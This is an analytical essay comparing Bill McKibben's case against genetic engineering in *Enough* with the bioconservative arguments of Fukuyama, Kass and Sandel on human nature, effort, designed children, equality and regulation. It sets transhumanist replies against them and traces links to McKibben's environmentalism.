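# Bill McKibben and the bioconservatives: agreement and difference with Fukuyama, Kass and Sandel

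## Four writers and the debate over redesigning people

Bill McKibben, an American environmental writer, argued in the early 2000s that people should not use technology to redesign human beings. Francis Fukuyama, a political scientist, Leon Kass, a physician turned ethicist, and Michael Sandel, a political philosopher, published arguments against similar uses of technology between 2002 and 2004. Critics came to call such writers bioconservatives, a term that covers anyone who writes against using technology to change human nature, whatever their party politics. The people who use the term are mostly opponents, including transhumanists, who hold that people should be free to use technology to exceed present human limits.

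### What was in prospect around 2000

In 1997 scientists in Scotland announced Dolly, a sheep they had cloned from an adult animal. The news caused widespread worry about cloned people, as Sandel (2004) recalls in *The Case Against Perfection*. Most scientists thought the procedure was likely to produce children with serious abnormalities. The debate covered both reproductive cloning, which creates a cloned embryo in order to bring a child to birth, and research cloning, which creates one for laboratory use, for example as a source of stem cells. McKibben told an interviewer in Salon's *Human beings, as currently constituted, are good enough* (2003) that teams were already trying to clone human beings and would quite likely succeed.

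Germline engineering went further than copying. It changes the genes of an egg, sperm or embryo, so that later generations inherit the change. Somatic gene therapy changes genes in a patient's body cells, and the patient's children do not inherit the result. By the early 2000s researchers had done germline engineering in animals. Sandel describes mice whose makers had inserted extra copies of a memory-related gene at the embryo stage. The mice learned faster, remembered longer, and passed the improvement to their offspring. Salon reported that early in 2003 a University of Wisconsin team made targeted genetic changes in human embryonic stem cells, though this was still far from producing a genetically modified child.

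Parents could already choose among embryos without altering any. In pre-implantation genetic diagnosis, doctors fertilize several eggs in a dish, grow the embryos for about three days to the eight-cell stage, test them, and implant the ones the parents want. Clinics developed the procedure to screen for genetic disease. It adds no genes beyond the parents' own, so a person can reject germline engineering and still accept embryo screening in some cases, as McKibben did.

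In *Beyond Therapy* (2003), the President's Council on Bioethics reviewed research on slowing aging through caloric restriction, genetic manipulation, hormone treatments and work on telomeres (the caps at the ends of chromosomes). The Council thought that the maximum human lifespan, as well as the average, might increase in the foreseeable future. It also expected that people might soon have computer chips implanted in their bodies and brains, starting with devices to help the blind see and the deaf hear.

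Enthusiasts expected much more than that. George Gessert, who reviewed McKibben's *Enough* for the arts-and-science journal *Leonardo*, describes the forecasts of Lee Silver, a Princeton molecular biologist. Silver speculated in 1997 that by 2350 society might consist of 10% "GenRich", whose parents or ancestors had bought them better genes, and 90% "Naturals", with the GenRich running the economy and the media. He suggested there might be four human species by 2600. The robotics pioneer Hans Moravec, commenting on a story about an android who longs to be human, compared that wish to a person's wanting to become an ape. These writers use "posthuman" to mean a being so altered or enhanced that it may no longer count as human.

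Experts disagreed at the time about how seriously to take such forecasts. Salon noted that some doubted the technology would ever get so far, while others thought it was a matter of time. The Texas Observer quotes the science writer Natalie Angier, who was "deeply skeptical" that anyone was close to producing designer babies. Gessert fairly defends McKibben on this point by arguing that the alarming picture came from people who wanted it to come true. There were also signs of demand. *Enough* includes the story of two California artists who set up a mock boutique called Gene Genies Worldwide, complete with brochures, and were deluged with serious inquiries, according to The New York Review of Books.

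### Treatment and enhancement

Almost nobody in this debate objected to curing the sick. To identify what critics did object to, the President's Council on Bioethics, under Kass, began with the obvious distinction between therapy and enhancement. It defined therapy as the use of biotechnology to restore people with known diseases, disabilities or impairments to a normal state of health. It defined enhancement as the use of biotechnology to alter the normal workings of body and mind and increase a person's native capacities. Gene therapy for cystic fibrosis is therapy, while giving steroids to Olympic athletes is enhancement. Insurers relied on the same distinction when they decided what to pay for.

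The Council nevertheless concluded that the distinction between therapy and enhancement was not an adequate basis for the moral argument. One problem is the wording. Every successful therapy enhances somebody, and it is unclear whether enhancing a capacity means increasing it or improving it, so a stronger memory and the selective erasure of memories might both count. A more serious problem is that both terms depend on an idea of health, and so on an idea of what is normal. Height, intelligence and cheerfulness all vary by degree. If doctors may help people near the bottom because they are at a disadvantage, average people can argue that they are also at a disadvantage relative to those above them.

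Growth hormone shows the problem in practice. The Council asks whether it is therapy to give the hormone to a child with a genetic form of dwarfism but not to "a short fellow who is just unhappy to be short". If short people then reach average height, those who used to be average become the short ones and can cite the precedent. The hormone's use was already expanding. Sandel reports that by 1996 about 40 percent of growth-hormone prescriptions were for uses the regulator had not approved. The US Food and Drug Administration later approved the drug, he writes, for healthy children who had no hormone deficiency but whose projected adult height was in the bottom one percent (under five feet three inches for boys and four feet eleven for girls).

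These difficulties need not make the distinction between therapy and enhancement unsound, since a distinction can hold despite borderline cases, and the Council itself kept using the two words as shorthand. Its better argument is that even a correct classification leaves the moral question open. A drug that a healthy person takes to concentrate is an enhancement, and may be harmless. Enabling women to bear children after menopause, or sixty-year-old men to keep playing professional ice hockey, restores a lost function but might still be a dubious use of medicine. The Council therefore proposed to ask which uses of biotechnical power are good, and organized its report around the desires that people bring to it: better children, superior performance, ageless bodies, and happy souls.

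Sandel was a member of that Council, and his essay relies on the distinction more than the report's reasoning seems to justify. He writes that medical intervention to heal "does not desecrate nature but honors it."

### The Council and the four writers

George W. Bush created the President's Council on Bioethics by executive order on 28 November 2001. It advised the president and held public discussions but could not make law. The White House's *President Names Members of Bioethics Council* (2002) lists Kass as chairman and seventeen other members, including Fukuyama and Sandel. The Council's first report, *Human Cloning and Human Dignity* (2002), and *Beyond Therapy* also list all three as members. McKibben is not on any of these lists.

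The Council's members did not all agree. Bush's critics thought it was stacked with conservatives, according to the Encyclopedia.com entry *President's Council on Bioethics*, but it also included strong proponents of biotechnology, such as the cell biologist Elizabeth Blackburn and the neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga. All three writers had left the Council before it closed in June 2009, the date given in The New Atlantis' *The President's Council on Bioethics*.

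Francis Fukuyama taught international political economy at Johns Hopkins University and was already famous for *The End of History and the Last Man*, a book about the triumph of liberal democracy. The Encyclopedia.com entry counts him among the Council's conservatives. His main text in this debate is *Our Posthuman Future* (2002). The Christian Science Monitor's *Please, sir, could I have less?* summarizes it as a warning that genetic engineering could end society as people had known it.

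Leon Kass trained as a physician and took a doctorate in biochemistry at Harvard. He did research in molecular biology at the National Institutes of Health before, in the words of the President's Council on Bioethics' page *Leon R. Kass, M.D., Ph.D*, "shifting directions from doing science to thinking about its human meaning". He was a professor at the University of Chicago and a fellow of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative research institute, and he chaired the Council until 2005. He set out his own views in *Life, Liberty and the Defense of Dignity* (2002). The Council's report *Beyond Therapy* is harder to attribute to him, because it came out of twenty-two public sessions and its preface warns that not every member shared every concern in it. But Kass signed it as chairman, and the psychotherapist Gary Greenberg, in his essay *After Nature* (*Harper's Magazine*, March 2004),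 found that it borrowed heavily from Kass's book.

Bill McKibben was a journalist and environmentalist with no post in bioethics. He had made his name with *The End of Nature* (1989), which Greenberg calls the first important book about global warming. His politics were green and left of centre, and he told Salon that he wanted to persuade progressives, not to build alliances with social conservatives. In *Enough: Staying Human in an Engineered Age* (2003), he extended his subject from what people were doing to the planet to what they might do to themselves. The Texas Observer's reviewer found the book closer to Wendell Berry and John McPhee, two American writers on land and nature, than to Fukuyama.

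Michael Sandel taught political philosophy at Harvard. In *The Hubris of Genetic Enhancement*, published in The New York Sun, Yuval Levin, who had worked on the Council's staff, describes him as "no conservative" and an unusual kind of liberal. Levin liked most of Sandel's argument against enhancement but thought his defense of stem cell research on unimplanted embryos was very badly reasoned. Sandel published "The Case Against Perfection" as an essay in *The Atlantic Monthly* in April 2004 and expanded it into a short book of the same title (Sandel, 2007).

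*Enough* came out on 2 April 2003, according to its Kirkus Reviews notice, a year before Sandel's essay, so McKibben cannot have been replying to the essay. The core of the essay's argument, with some of the same sentences, was already in *What's Wrong with Enhancement* (Sandel 2002), a paper Sandel put before the Council in December 2002, four months before *Enough* was published. The essay's later date is therefore not a reason to conclude that Sandel got the idea from McKibben.

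Sandel did not present himself as part of a group either. His 2004 essay mentions none of the other three, and Levin found it strange that the 2007 book never refers readers to *Beyond Therapy*, the project for which Sandel had written the original paper. The Council did cite its own members. The bibliography of *Beyond Therapy* lists Fukuyama's book, two pieces by Kass and Sandel's paper. It also lists Silver's forecasts, but not McKibben's *Enough*, which had been out for six months.

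### What McKibben asked for in *Enough*

McKibben bases his proposal on what he calls the "enough point", past which more technological power takes away more than it gives. He did not think that all of medicine, or all of genetics, had reached it. He told Salon that somatic gene therapy "seems OK within appropriate bounds", provided that it treats existing people who already have some problem and that they cannot pass the changes on. He added that it could be misused and needed careful governing. He thought germline engineering was past the enough point.

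The interviewer asked McKibben to consider a person at high risk of diabetes who goes to a fertility clinic when a genetic fix is available. McKibben answered that for a truly tragic inherited disease, such as cystic fibrosis, parents could use embryo screening instead. He flatly opposed engineering embryos against problems that might someday develop, calling it "the double black diamond ski slope of all slippery slopes."

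So McKibben rejected germline engineering even for medical purposes. He mainly distinguishes heritable changes from non-heritable ones, rather than treatment from enhancement, and this spares him some of the Council's difficulties. Whether a change is heritable is a question of biology, which can be answered without deciding what counts as normal height. But this distinction doesn't rule out enhancements that nobody inherits, such as the muscle-building gene injections that trouble Sandel. For those, McKibben has to rely on his other condition, that the patient should have "some problem", which brings back the Council's puzzle about the short fellow.

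According to McKibben's website, *Enough* explores robotics and nanotechnology (building things atom by atom) as well as genetic engineering, each of which might carry people past a point of no return. He did not oppose every robot, but Gessert reports that he drew the line at the "world-destroying potentialities" of robotics and nanotechnology. Greenberg names the pursuit of immortality as one of the book's two main targets, along with the engineering of children.

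McKibben called for relinquishment, a collective decision not to develop a technology that could be developed. "We can decide not to do something that we are able to do," he writes, in a passage that NetFuture quotes. He was vaguer about the means. When Salon asked whether he wanted laws against human germline engineering, he said where the line should fall but did not describe a law. Still, he was asking people to stop, whereas the Council ended three hundred pages of misgivings with the hope that its report "might spark and inform a public debate". Greenberg compared this ending to the preacher Jonathan Edwards closing a sermon by inviting the congregation to go forth and think about it.

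## The shared case for keeping human limits

McKibben's call to stop and the Council's milder misgivings draw on the same five claims. Human nature has moral authority, so people should not alter it at will. Limits, effort and death help give life meaning. Designing a child wrongs the child or corrupts the parent. Enhancement threatens political equality. The decision about whether to enhance belongs to politics, not to individual buyers. Someone can accept one of these claims without accepting the rest, for example by fearing a genetic upper class while still wanting to live to 200.

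### Human nature as a moral guide

Fukuyama (2002) argued in *Our Posthuman Future*, a talk about his book of the same name, that human rights rest on an understanding of human nature. In the book, he calls the shared human essence "Factor X", meaning what remains of a person once everything accidental, such as race, sex, culture, talent and wealth, is taken away. *Notes on ‘Our Posthuman Future’, by Francis Fukuyama*, by the podcaster Joseph Walker, reproduces the main passages. In them, Fukuyama refuses to equate Factor X with reason, language, moral choice or emotion alone. He describes it as all of these "coming together in a human whole", and says every member of the species has the genes to grow into one.

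Fukuyama bases rights on human nature because he thinks the alternatives fail. In his view, people will not reach political agreement about God, and rights that exist only by law or custom differ from place to place. The standard objection is that no fact about what people are like can settle what anyone ought to do. He answers that wants, needs, happiness and health connect such facts to what people ought to do, and that getting from human nature to a list of rights takes philosophical argument about human ends. This is a large concession, because which rights people have then depends on that argument, which selects from the candidates found in human nature.

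Nick Bostrom, a transhumanist philosopher at Oxford, disputed Fukuyama's appeal to a human essence. In a magazine feature on the world's most dangerous ideas, Fukuyama (2004), in *Transhumanism*, had written that equal rights presuppose such an essence and that transhumanists want to modify it. Bostrom (2004), in *Transhumanism*, identified three assumptions in this argument: that there is a unique human essence, that only beings who have it deserve equal rights, and that enhancement would remove it. The second assumption looks false if the essence is narrowly biological, since nobody would deny moral standing to a visitor from space who was conscious and could tell right from wrong. If the essence is something broader, such as the capacity for moral agency, the third assumption looks false, since a better memory or a longer life does not take that capacity away.

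*In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (Bostrom, 2005) distinguishes two senses in which people use "dignity". It can mean moral status, the inalienable right to a basic level of respect, or it can mean excellence or nobility, which people have in very different amounts. Bostrom sees no reason why a posthuman should lack either.

Fukuyama can reply that he is making a prediction about politics. Following Nietzsche, he expects that once people stop seeing a clear line around humanity, they will start ranking one another within it too. But he has since had trouble drawing that line himself. When Walker, in *Francis Fukuyama — AGI and the Recommencement of History* (2025), asked whether Neanderthals and Denisovans (another extinct human group) would have had rights, Fukuyama said the case "poses a real problem". He would protect such beings from cruelty but perhaps not let them vote. He also thought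 that many animals come close to having parts of Factor X. These answers are sensible, but they imply that moral status comes in degrees. Even a friendly reviewer in The Christian Century found Factor X thin and asked why faith, hope and love were missing from it.

Fukuyama has a stronger argument that doesn't depend on a human essence. In the 2004 article, he wrote that human traits are connected and the good ones depend on the bad, so people who never felt jealousy would never feel love. Changing one trait would therefore change others, with results that nobody can foresee. This argument gives a reason for caution, but it weakens with every enhancement that turns out to be safe.

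Kass thought nature should offer more than a warning about side effects. In the essay *Ageless Bodies, Happy Souls*, Kass (2003) develops his view by correcting Sandel, whose paper for the Council he had read. Sandel's main idea is giftedness, the fact that our talents and our children are not wholly our own doing. Kass agreed that we learn modesty from this idea. But he noted that nature's gifts include smallpox, malaria and Alzheimer's disease, and that people can't use general gratitude to decide which gifts to keep and which to fight. He added that "given" can mean either bestowed or fixed, like the givens of a mathematical proof. He thought people need to respect their particular nature as human beings, but only if something in that nature is good.

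Bostrom quoted part of this passage and answered that human nature is also a source of murder, rape and racism. This doesn't fully answer Kass, who had said that nature should guide us only if it is good. But Kass still has to explain which parts of human nature are good. His candidates are procreation, the life cycle, erotic longing and death, and his case depends almost entirely on them rather than on the word "nature".

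The case also cannot depend on disgust, which many readers associate with Kass. In a 1997 *New Republic* article, he had promoted "the wisdom of repugnance". Greenberg objected that repugnance is unreliable because it does not reliably distinguish homosexuality from homicide. By 2003 Kass was more careful. He admitted that initial repugnance is hard to turn into sound moral argument, asked whether there was wisdom in it, and looked for reasons. Repugnance of this kind can start an inquiry but proves nothing by itself.

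In *Design-a-kid*, an article in The Christian Century, McKibben (2003) argues that the ability to restrain themselves, rather than a Factor X, sets human beings apart. He describes people as "the sum of our limits". On this view, human nature is something a person exercises, so an enhanced person might presumably exercise it too. McKibben denies this, for a reason that involves the claim about meaning.

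### Effort, limits and death

McKibben had already written a book about running marathons, as The New York Review of Books notes, and running is his favourite test of what people would lose through enhancement. An ordinary runner has doubts at mile 23. McKibben thinks a person designed for athletics would not, because that person would always choose more speed and power and would no longer feel the wish to stop. He calls the ordinary runner's inner conflict consciousness itself, and credits such conflict with novels, rock-climbing, churchgoing and the difficulties of family life.

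Kass defends effort because it lets people understand how they change. People who face frightening things can see how doing so might make them braver, but if a pill removes their fear, they take no part in the change and feel it without understanding why it happened. Kass also asks whether he would know any physics if chips in his brain downloaded a physics textbook. But he doesn't object to a drug that steadies a surgeon's hand or stops a concert pianist's palms from sweating, because the drug is not the source of the excellence.

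Sandel disagrees with both of them about effort. He argues that nobody thinks a mediocre basketball player who trains harder than Michael Jordan deserves a bigger contract, and that fans also admire players like Joe DiMaggio, whose gifts look effortless. He therefore describes enhancement as "a kind of high-tech striving". Sandel fears too much human will, whereas McKibben fears that engineered people will have no real will left. The two complaints are different but compatible, since Sandel's is about the parents' will and McKibben's is about the child's.

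Ronald Bailey, a libertarian science writer, answered McKibben in Reason's *Enough Already*. He argued that climbers who use ropes and pitons still find climbing hard, and that a climber with better genes would find mountains that tested her. Nicholas Agar, a philosopher who defended parents' genetic choices in *Liberal Eugenics* (2004), replied similarly that enhanced people would take up harder projects. This reply seems decisive against the fear that strong people will run out of difficulties. It is weaker against McKibben's example of a runner who no longer wonders whether to go on, because a harder challenge would not restore her doubt. But then McKibben's argument applies to engineered motives and not to engineered lungs.

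McKibben and Kass hold similar views on death. In a passage that Reason quotes, McKibben writes that without mortality there would be no time, because all moments would be equal and the future would stretch out "endlessly flat". Kass holds that mortality makes possible seriousness, virtue, a taste for beauty, and the ties that come with having children. He extends the argument to modest gains in lifespan. If the old kept the bodies of thirty-year-olds, sons would never surpass their fathers, and nobody would have much reason to make way for the next generation. He also quotes Montaigne on how illness makes death easier to accept by loosening a person's hold on life.

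Bailey answers that people who find endless life empty can end it, so immortality is "a self-correcting problem". This is a good reply to McKibben's worry that such a life would feel flat, since each person could judge that for himself. It is much weaker against Kass's point about the generations, because young people would still be waiting to take over from everyone who chose to keep living.

Fukuyama's objections to longer life also concern society more than the individual. He granted that nearly everyone wants to live longer, but called the combined effect disastrous. He reasoned that people form their outlook by about thirty and rarely change it, so politics and science advance "one funeral at a time". If people lived longer, great-great-grandfathers would compete for jobs with their great-great-grandchildren. He also worried about pensions, because Japan had four workers for every retired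 person and would have two in another twenty-five years. When Walker interviewed him, he still opposed life extension and added the economic cost of people who spend their last ten or twenty years with a chronic degenerative disease. These objections don't depend on death being good for the person who dies, and societies might ease the competition for jobs with term limits or second careers. Fukuyama himself expected people to retrain at forty or fifty, though he thought the adjustment would be painful.

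### The engineered pianist

In *Enough*, McKibben imagines a girl whose parents have engineered her to be a concert pianist. She will be "a player piano as much as a human" (quoted in Greenberg), never certain whether her playing comes from her own skill and devotion or from what her parents bought. McKibben says her parents have robbed her of the chance to make music her own, or to choose something else.

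McKibben describes two losses for the engineered child, one of choice and one of authorship. The extract on his website concentrates on authorship. A girl of sixteen is happy without knowing why, and cannot tell whether she is falling in love or an inserted chromosome is raising her serotonin. If her parents paid for intelligence, she can't be sure that even her questions are hers. The magazine article adds the loss of choice. McKibben admits that parents have always tried to mould their children, but says that growing up mostly means rebelling against those efforts. A child can stop taking Prozac, but it is hard to rebel against proteins.

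Bailey argued in Reason that McKibben treats genes as destiny. Identical twins share all their genes, yet by Bailey's figures they correlate only 60 to 70 percent in traits such as intelligence and personality. In his view, a child with a brain good enough to see why Heidegger is wrong would still have to study him, and a child with nimble fingers would still have to practise. He added that no child consents to the genes she gets by chance either. Greenberg, who had more sympathy with McKibben's aims, also doubted that an engineered child could ever be the player piano McKibben described.

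These objections seriously weaken McKibben's argument. If genes only incline a child towards music, she can still give up the piano, and if she keeps playing, much of her playing is her own achievement because she has practised. McKibben can fall back on the narrower claim that an inclination chosen by parents differs from one that arises by chance, because the parents had a plan for the child. The pianist could then reasonably mind that somebody else wanted this for her and altered her genes to encourage it. Her complaint would be about her parents' attitude towards her, which is where Sandel thought the argument should have begun.

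Sandel uses the musical child to reject the argument from autonomy. He says it wrongly implies that children without a designing parent choose their own traits, when a genetic lottery determines them. It also does not cover adults who enhance themselves. So for Sandel the pianist has lost no freedom she would otherwise have had. The wrong is her parents' hubris, their "drive to master the mystery of birth". Parenthood ought to teach what the theologian William F. May calls "openness to the unbidden", because parents love children whose qualities they did not pick. Parents who design a child to be a pianist miss that lesson in humility, even if they turn out to be kind.

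An obvious objection is that if parents may pay for years of piano lessons, they should also be allowed to pay for a gene. Sandel accepts much of the comparison, but he thinks the resemblance between genetic design and the high-pressure child-rearing of ambitious parents counts against the child-rearing. He still thinks parents have a duty to develop a child's gifts, but he gives no rule for telling when cultivation becomes mastery, so Kass's complaint about giftedness applies here too. Sandel would have to reply that an attitude can be wrong without a rule to mark its boundary. Parents do recognise an overbearing father at the tennis court, even if they can't say how many lessons are too many.

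Kass also considers a musical family, in which musician parents select a child with genes for perfect pitch. He calls the case "relatively innocent", but thinks it would add to the control parents already have and to the risk of despotic rule within the family. His concern for what the child undergoes puts him nearer to McKibben than to Sandel. He likens ordinary upbringing to teaching a young bird to fly, and contrasts it with making an elephant tap dance. This comparison relies on an idea of what children are naturally for, which lets Kass draw a clearer line than Sandel between acceptable and unacceptable ways of shaping a child, though only for readers who share that idea.

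Fukuyama says little about the girl herself. In the 2002 talk, he uses musicians who give their children greater musical ability as an example of humanity dividing into different types, which harms everyone outside the talented families. He does mention a medical danger to the child, a side effect that might not appear until she is sixty and her parents are dead.

Bostrom tests all these arguments with a parody in which playing Mozart to pregnant women makes their children more musical. He argues that nobody would ban the practice on the ground that a young violinist might be upset to learn that her parents had "programmed" her talent. He thinks a child with selected genes has as much choice over her life as any other child, and that talents open more paths than they close. The parody applies directly to McKibben's worry about authorship, but Sandel could accept it and still question the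 parents' attitude in playing the music.

McKibben's example of a child engineered to be a pianist is also too easy a case for his argument. Agar's liberal eugenics, as Sandel describes it, lets parents improve a child's general capacities but not bias her choice of life plan, so it would rule out engineering a pianist. A child given a better memory and a stronger immune system, who is free to take up the piano or ignore it, is a harder case for McKibben. His objection about choice hardly applies to her, so he would have to rely on authorship or on the consequences for other people.

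### Equality

Thomas Jefferson wrote near the end of his life that nature had not made some people with saddles on their backs and others booted and spurred to ride them. Fukuyama took this as a fact on which democracy depends. Societies extended rights to women and to black people, he argued, as they came to see that these groups were not a lesser kind of human being. Genetic enhancement could make Jefferson's claim untrue, because the rich would buy it first and pass their advantages on to their children genetically.

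An audience member objected to Fukuyama that people are already born with very unequal abilities. Fukuyama replied that today's differences do not divide people into identifiable hereditary groups, and that luck evens things out over generations, since a tycoon's son is about as likely as not to be a good-for-nothing. Germline engineering would let the tycoon prevent this by altering his son's genes.

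McKibben agreed, writing that political equality could not survive the destruction of the idea that people are in fact equal. Bailey replied in Reason that people never were equal in fact, except as responsible agents who can tell right from wrong, and that this ability does not vary with IQ. He also expected genetic enhancement to become cheap enough for ordinary parents to buy their children advantages that others are now born with by luck. Bostrom doubted that there would be two camps and expected a continuum of people with different modifications. He also observed that the tallest 90 percent of the population could already enslave the shortest 10 percent but do not.

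The critics are logically right that equality before the law doesn't presuppose equal talent. Fukuyama's stronger argument is historical. He told Walker that medieval aristocrats ate better than the poor, grew taller and developed more mentally, and that the visible difference strengthened the belief in rank. History also supports Bostrom, since Western societies have extended full moral status to more people even though abilities differ. Neither example settles what would happen if the differences between people were larger than they have ever been.

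Sandel and Kass both treat unequal access as a secondary worry. Sandel says that if unfairness were the only problem, governments could subsidise enhancement for the poor. For him, the fundamental question is whether people should aspire to enhancement. Kass compares those who complain about access to a diner who protests: "The food is contaminated, but why are my portions so small?" He worries more that people will become alike as millions use the new powers to pursue the same fashionable traits.

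But Sandel has an egalitarian argument of his own, perhaps the most original of the group. He argues that successful people owe something to the unsuccessful because talent is luck, so those who have it are not entitled to everything it earns. Similarly, people pool their risks in insurance because they don't know who will fall ill, and the pool would collapse if the healthy could identify themselves and leave. If parents came to choose their children's talents, people would stop regarding talent as luck. They would blame parents for failing to choose the right traits, and solidarity would weaken because the rich would see themselves as self-made and the poor as unfit.

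This argument has a weakness, because the enhanced child did not earn her genes either. She was lucky to have parents who bought them, and if she thinks clearly, she should feel no more deserving than someone who inherits money. Sandel can answer that people who inherit money often feel they deserve it. His claim is about what people would come to feel, so it needs evidence about attitudes, which he does not have. He himself calls the danger "admittedly more speculative".

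### Who should decide

McKibben wanted individuals to resist engineering their children and to "help each other resist as a society". He offered three weak precedents. He praised fifteenth-century China for giving up its ocean-going fleet and Tokugawa Japan for giving up guns, but Bailey pointed out in Reason that autocrats made both decisions to control their subjects. McKibben's third example was the Amish, who choose their technologies by common consent. Bailey replied that the Amish live among neighbours who choose differently, and that people who dislike genetic enhancement can likewise refuse it and leave everybody else alone.

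That reply assumes that people will still be able to refuse without serious harm, which Kass gave reasons to doubt. If most children take drugs to improve their memory, parents who refuse may be accused of neglect, and a football player who stays clean among linemen on steroids risks serious injury. McKibben had the same concern when he called these "anti-choice technologies" that would first rob parents of their liberty. Kass, however, conceded that the subject seemed too abstract and remote for political action, and wrote only to "open the questions". Sandel denied that free choice makes eugenics innocent. He compared a sperm bank founded to breed geniuses with a commercial one that stocks whatever donors its customers want, and considered both eugenic because both turn children into products of design. It doesn't follow that the state should forbid either, and Sandel did not say it should.

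Fukuyama, who generally approved of the deregulation of the Reagan and Thatcher years, made the most practical case for regulating biotechnology. Parents in South Korea had used prenatal tests to choose sons, which made sense to each family, but by the early 1990s there were 122 boys for every 100 girls. Fukuyama reports that the government then enforced its existing laws and the ratio moved much closer to even. He wanted new agencies to steer biotechnology towards therapy and away from redesign.

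Bostrom preferred to leave the choice to individuals and parents, partly because of the coercive eugenics of twentieth-century governments. But he allowed the state to protect a future child from a harmful genetic change, and to intervene when someone uses these freedoms to harm another person. The Korean case would arguably justify intervention, because a shortage of girls harms people who had no say in it. To justify limits on enhancement in the same way, Fukuyama and McKibben would have to show comparable harm to bystanders, not only that enhancement makes pianists less authentic. The most likely candidates are the hereditary upper class and the arms race among parents.

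## What McKibben's environmentalism and left politics changed

McKibben made his name writing about harm to bystanders. In *The End of Nature* (1989), he explained how people who burn coal, oil and gas warm the planet for everyone else. But the book also contains an argument that doesn't depend on harm, which he later used against genetic engineering and then against AI.

### From the wild to the body

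McKibben calls this argument "amateur philosophy" in *A human environmentalism* (2026), an essay in his newsletter. He thinks a forest is wild because it grows and changes regardless of what people want from it. People had always cleared forests, but they could still find places beyond their reach. A warmer atmosphere affects every place, so even a valley nobody has visited now has weather that people helped to make. "We have deprived nature of its independence, and that is fatal to its meaning," he wrote in 1989.

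Farmers and loggers had changed the land for thousands of years, so McKibben has to explain why warming is different in kind. McKibben (2008), in *The challenge to environmentalism*, argued that a large enough change in quantity alters what a thing means. The atom bomb was in one sense only a bigger weapon, but it upset the old idea of war as an extension of statecraft. He makes the same kind of argument about "enough", that each new power over the body looks much like the one before until people cross a threshold.

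In *Enough* he applied the argument to people. In a passage that Reason quotes, he writes that meaning has been in decline "almost since the start of civilization", when people began to stop seeing spirits in trees and rocks. As Greenberg summarizes him, people were left with a limited chance to make meaning of their own lives. McKibben thinks they can do so because nobody designed their talents and moods. Germline engineering would end people's independence from human design, as warming had ended nature's. His example is the child engineered to play the piano. He later drew the parallel himself, telling Scientific American that AI and germline engineering challenge human nature just as climate change undermines nature.

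The parallel between changing the climate and engineering children is looser than McKibben makes it. Unlike a wild valley, a child is never independent of all human beings. An engineered child loses her independence from her parents' plans, but ordinary parents have plans for their children too. Carbon dioxide from one country also changes the weather in every other, whereas an altered gene stays in one family line unless many families buy it.

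A bigger difference is that the case against genetic engineering, unlike the case for fighting global warming, has to rest mostly on the argument about meaning. McKibben says the main reason to fight global warming is the havoc it causes, and that the loss of meaning explains "a sadness beneath the fear", but genetic engineering that worked as promised would cause no such havoc.

The journalist Chris Mooney replied in The American Prospect to McKibben's op-ed against cloning by attacking the idea of nature itself. Mooney argued that people are part of the natural world, so their science and even their cloning are natural too, however unprecedented. Science can describe nature, but someone who uses the word to condemn a practice is making a claim about how the world ought to be. This argument defeats anyone who thinks cloning is wrong simply because it is unnatural, but not quite McKibben,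 who uses "nature" to mean whatever happens without human direction. A dammed river and a free one obey the same physics, but people can still tell them apart and prefer the free one. McKibben still needs to give a reason for that preference, because smallpox was also independent of human wishes and few people miss it.

McKibben also wants people to belong to nature, which is hard to reconcile with wanting nature to be independent of them. He objects to physical immortality partly because it would mean a divorce "between us and the rest of creation". Bailey answered in Reason that an amicable separation might be good for both sides, since people who depend less on nature do it less harm. By McKibben's own standard this is a strong reply, because a forest that nobody needs is more independent than one that people log. McKibben could say that people who never died would stop feeling like creatures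 among other creatures. That may be true, but a change in how people feel would not make the forest less independent.

### Purpose, rights and gifts

Kass took his idea of nature from much older books. For the Council's first meeting he assigned Nathaniel Hawthorne's story "The Birthmark", in which an alchemist kills his wife by removing a blemish from her cheek. Greenberg notes that *Beyond Therapy* also refers to Aristotle, Plato and Montaigne. For Aristotle, a living thing's nature includes the end towards which it grows. Kass needs something like this when he separates nature's good gifts from smallpox, or compares bringing up a child to teaching a young bird to fly. McKibben's idea of nature includes no such ends, so he has less basis for deciding what to keep, but he doesn't have to persuade readers that human life has a built-in purpose.

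Both men also drew on religion. Kass, an observant Jew, ends a chapter on technology and democracy with the biblical saying that wisdom begins in the fear of the Lord. McKibben asks readers to survey the present world "and proclaim it good", much as God does in Genesis. He also retells the temptation of Jesus, casting the devil as "the nano-technologist of his day". Greenberg found the overlap funny, writing that the Council's praise of a life "mindful of time's limits" could have hung on the wall of a sixties commune.

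Fukuyama's purpose was more political. He wanted to protect liberal democracy, and he valued human nature as the basis of equal rights. That is no reason to grieve over a valley whose weather people have changed, so his argument cannot link genetic engineering to climate change as McKibben's does.

Sandel's ethic of the gift comes closest to McKibben's argument, since both men value things partly because nobody willed them. They differ on how much intention matters. Sandel objects to the drive for mastery, so he would fault parents who try to design a child even if they fail. McKibben judges by what has happened to the child or the forest, so he thinks burning coal ended nature even though nobody burned it to master the weather.

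### Growth, markets and blame

McKibben's "enough" is also a limit on the economy. He wrote in 2008 that for two centuries people had generally agreed to whatever made the economy larger, and had come to rely on it for meaning, as earlier societies relied on the church. He thought the economy could no longer provide that meaning, partly because consumption was driving the environmental crisis and partly because people in a glutted society get little more pleasure from buying things. He hoped for smaller economies and closer communities, and reported that people at farmers' markets talk to each other ten times as often as supermarket customers do. Much of this comes from Wendell Berry. When Berry died in August 2026, McKibben credited Berry's essays with launching ten thousand farmers' markets (*Two Men*, 2026).

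McKibben could be wry about his own restraint. In an essay quoted in The Nation's profile, he wrote "I consume inconvenience" and admitted that it fed his sense of superiority. He does not want less of every technology. In 2008 he observed that committed environmentalists now cared more about building windmills than about protecting birds from the blades, because climate change would kill far more birds. Otchere (2026), in *The green transition is seen as a path forward*, describes a debate between McKibben and Mark Roller over whether a "solar revolution" can address a crisis of ecological overshoot. Critics of the green transition call it a technological fix, a charge McKibben has made more often than he has faced it.

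Kass mainly blamed liberalism, meaning the philosophy of individual rights and not the American left. In *Life, Liberty and the Defense of Dignity*, he wrote that older ideas of human dignity had once counterbalanced the doctrine of rights, but that liberalism and the modern project of mastering nature had together weakened them. In his view, the right to pursue happiness had become compatible with "utter self-indulgence". Kass wanted people to recover those older ideas and accept their limits. Greenberg more critically described this as "a call to stay in line".

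In *Beyond Therapy*, the Council also blamed business, accusing the drug industry of manufacturing desires "almost as effectively as pills" and observing that entrepreneurs often stimulate consumer demand and sometimes create it. This surprised Greenberg, because the panel included Fukuyama and the columnist Charles Krauthammer, who had both praised free markets. But the Council proposed no remedy for the market pressure it described. Greenberg thought that its argument, taken to its conclusion, would have challenged the market itself, and that the Council instead treated the market as part of the natural order.

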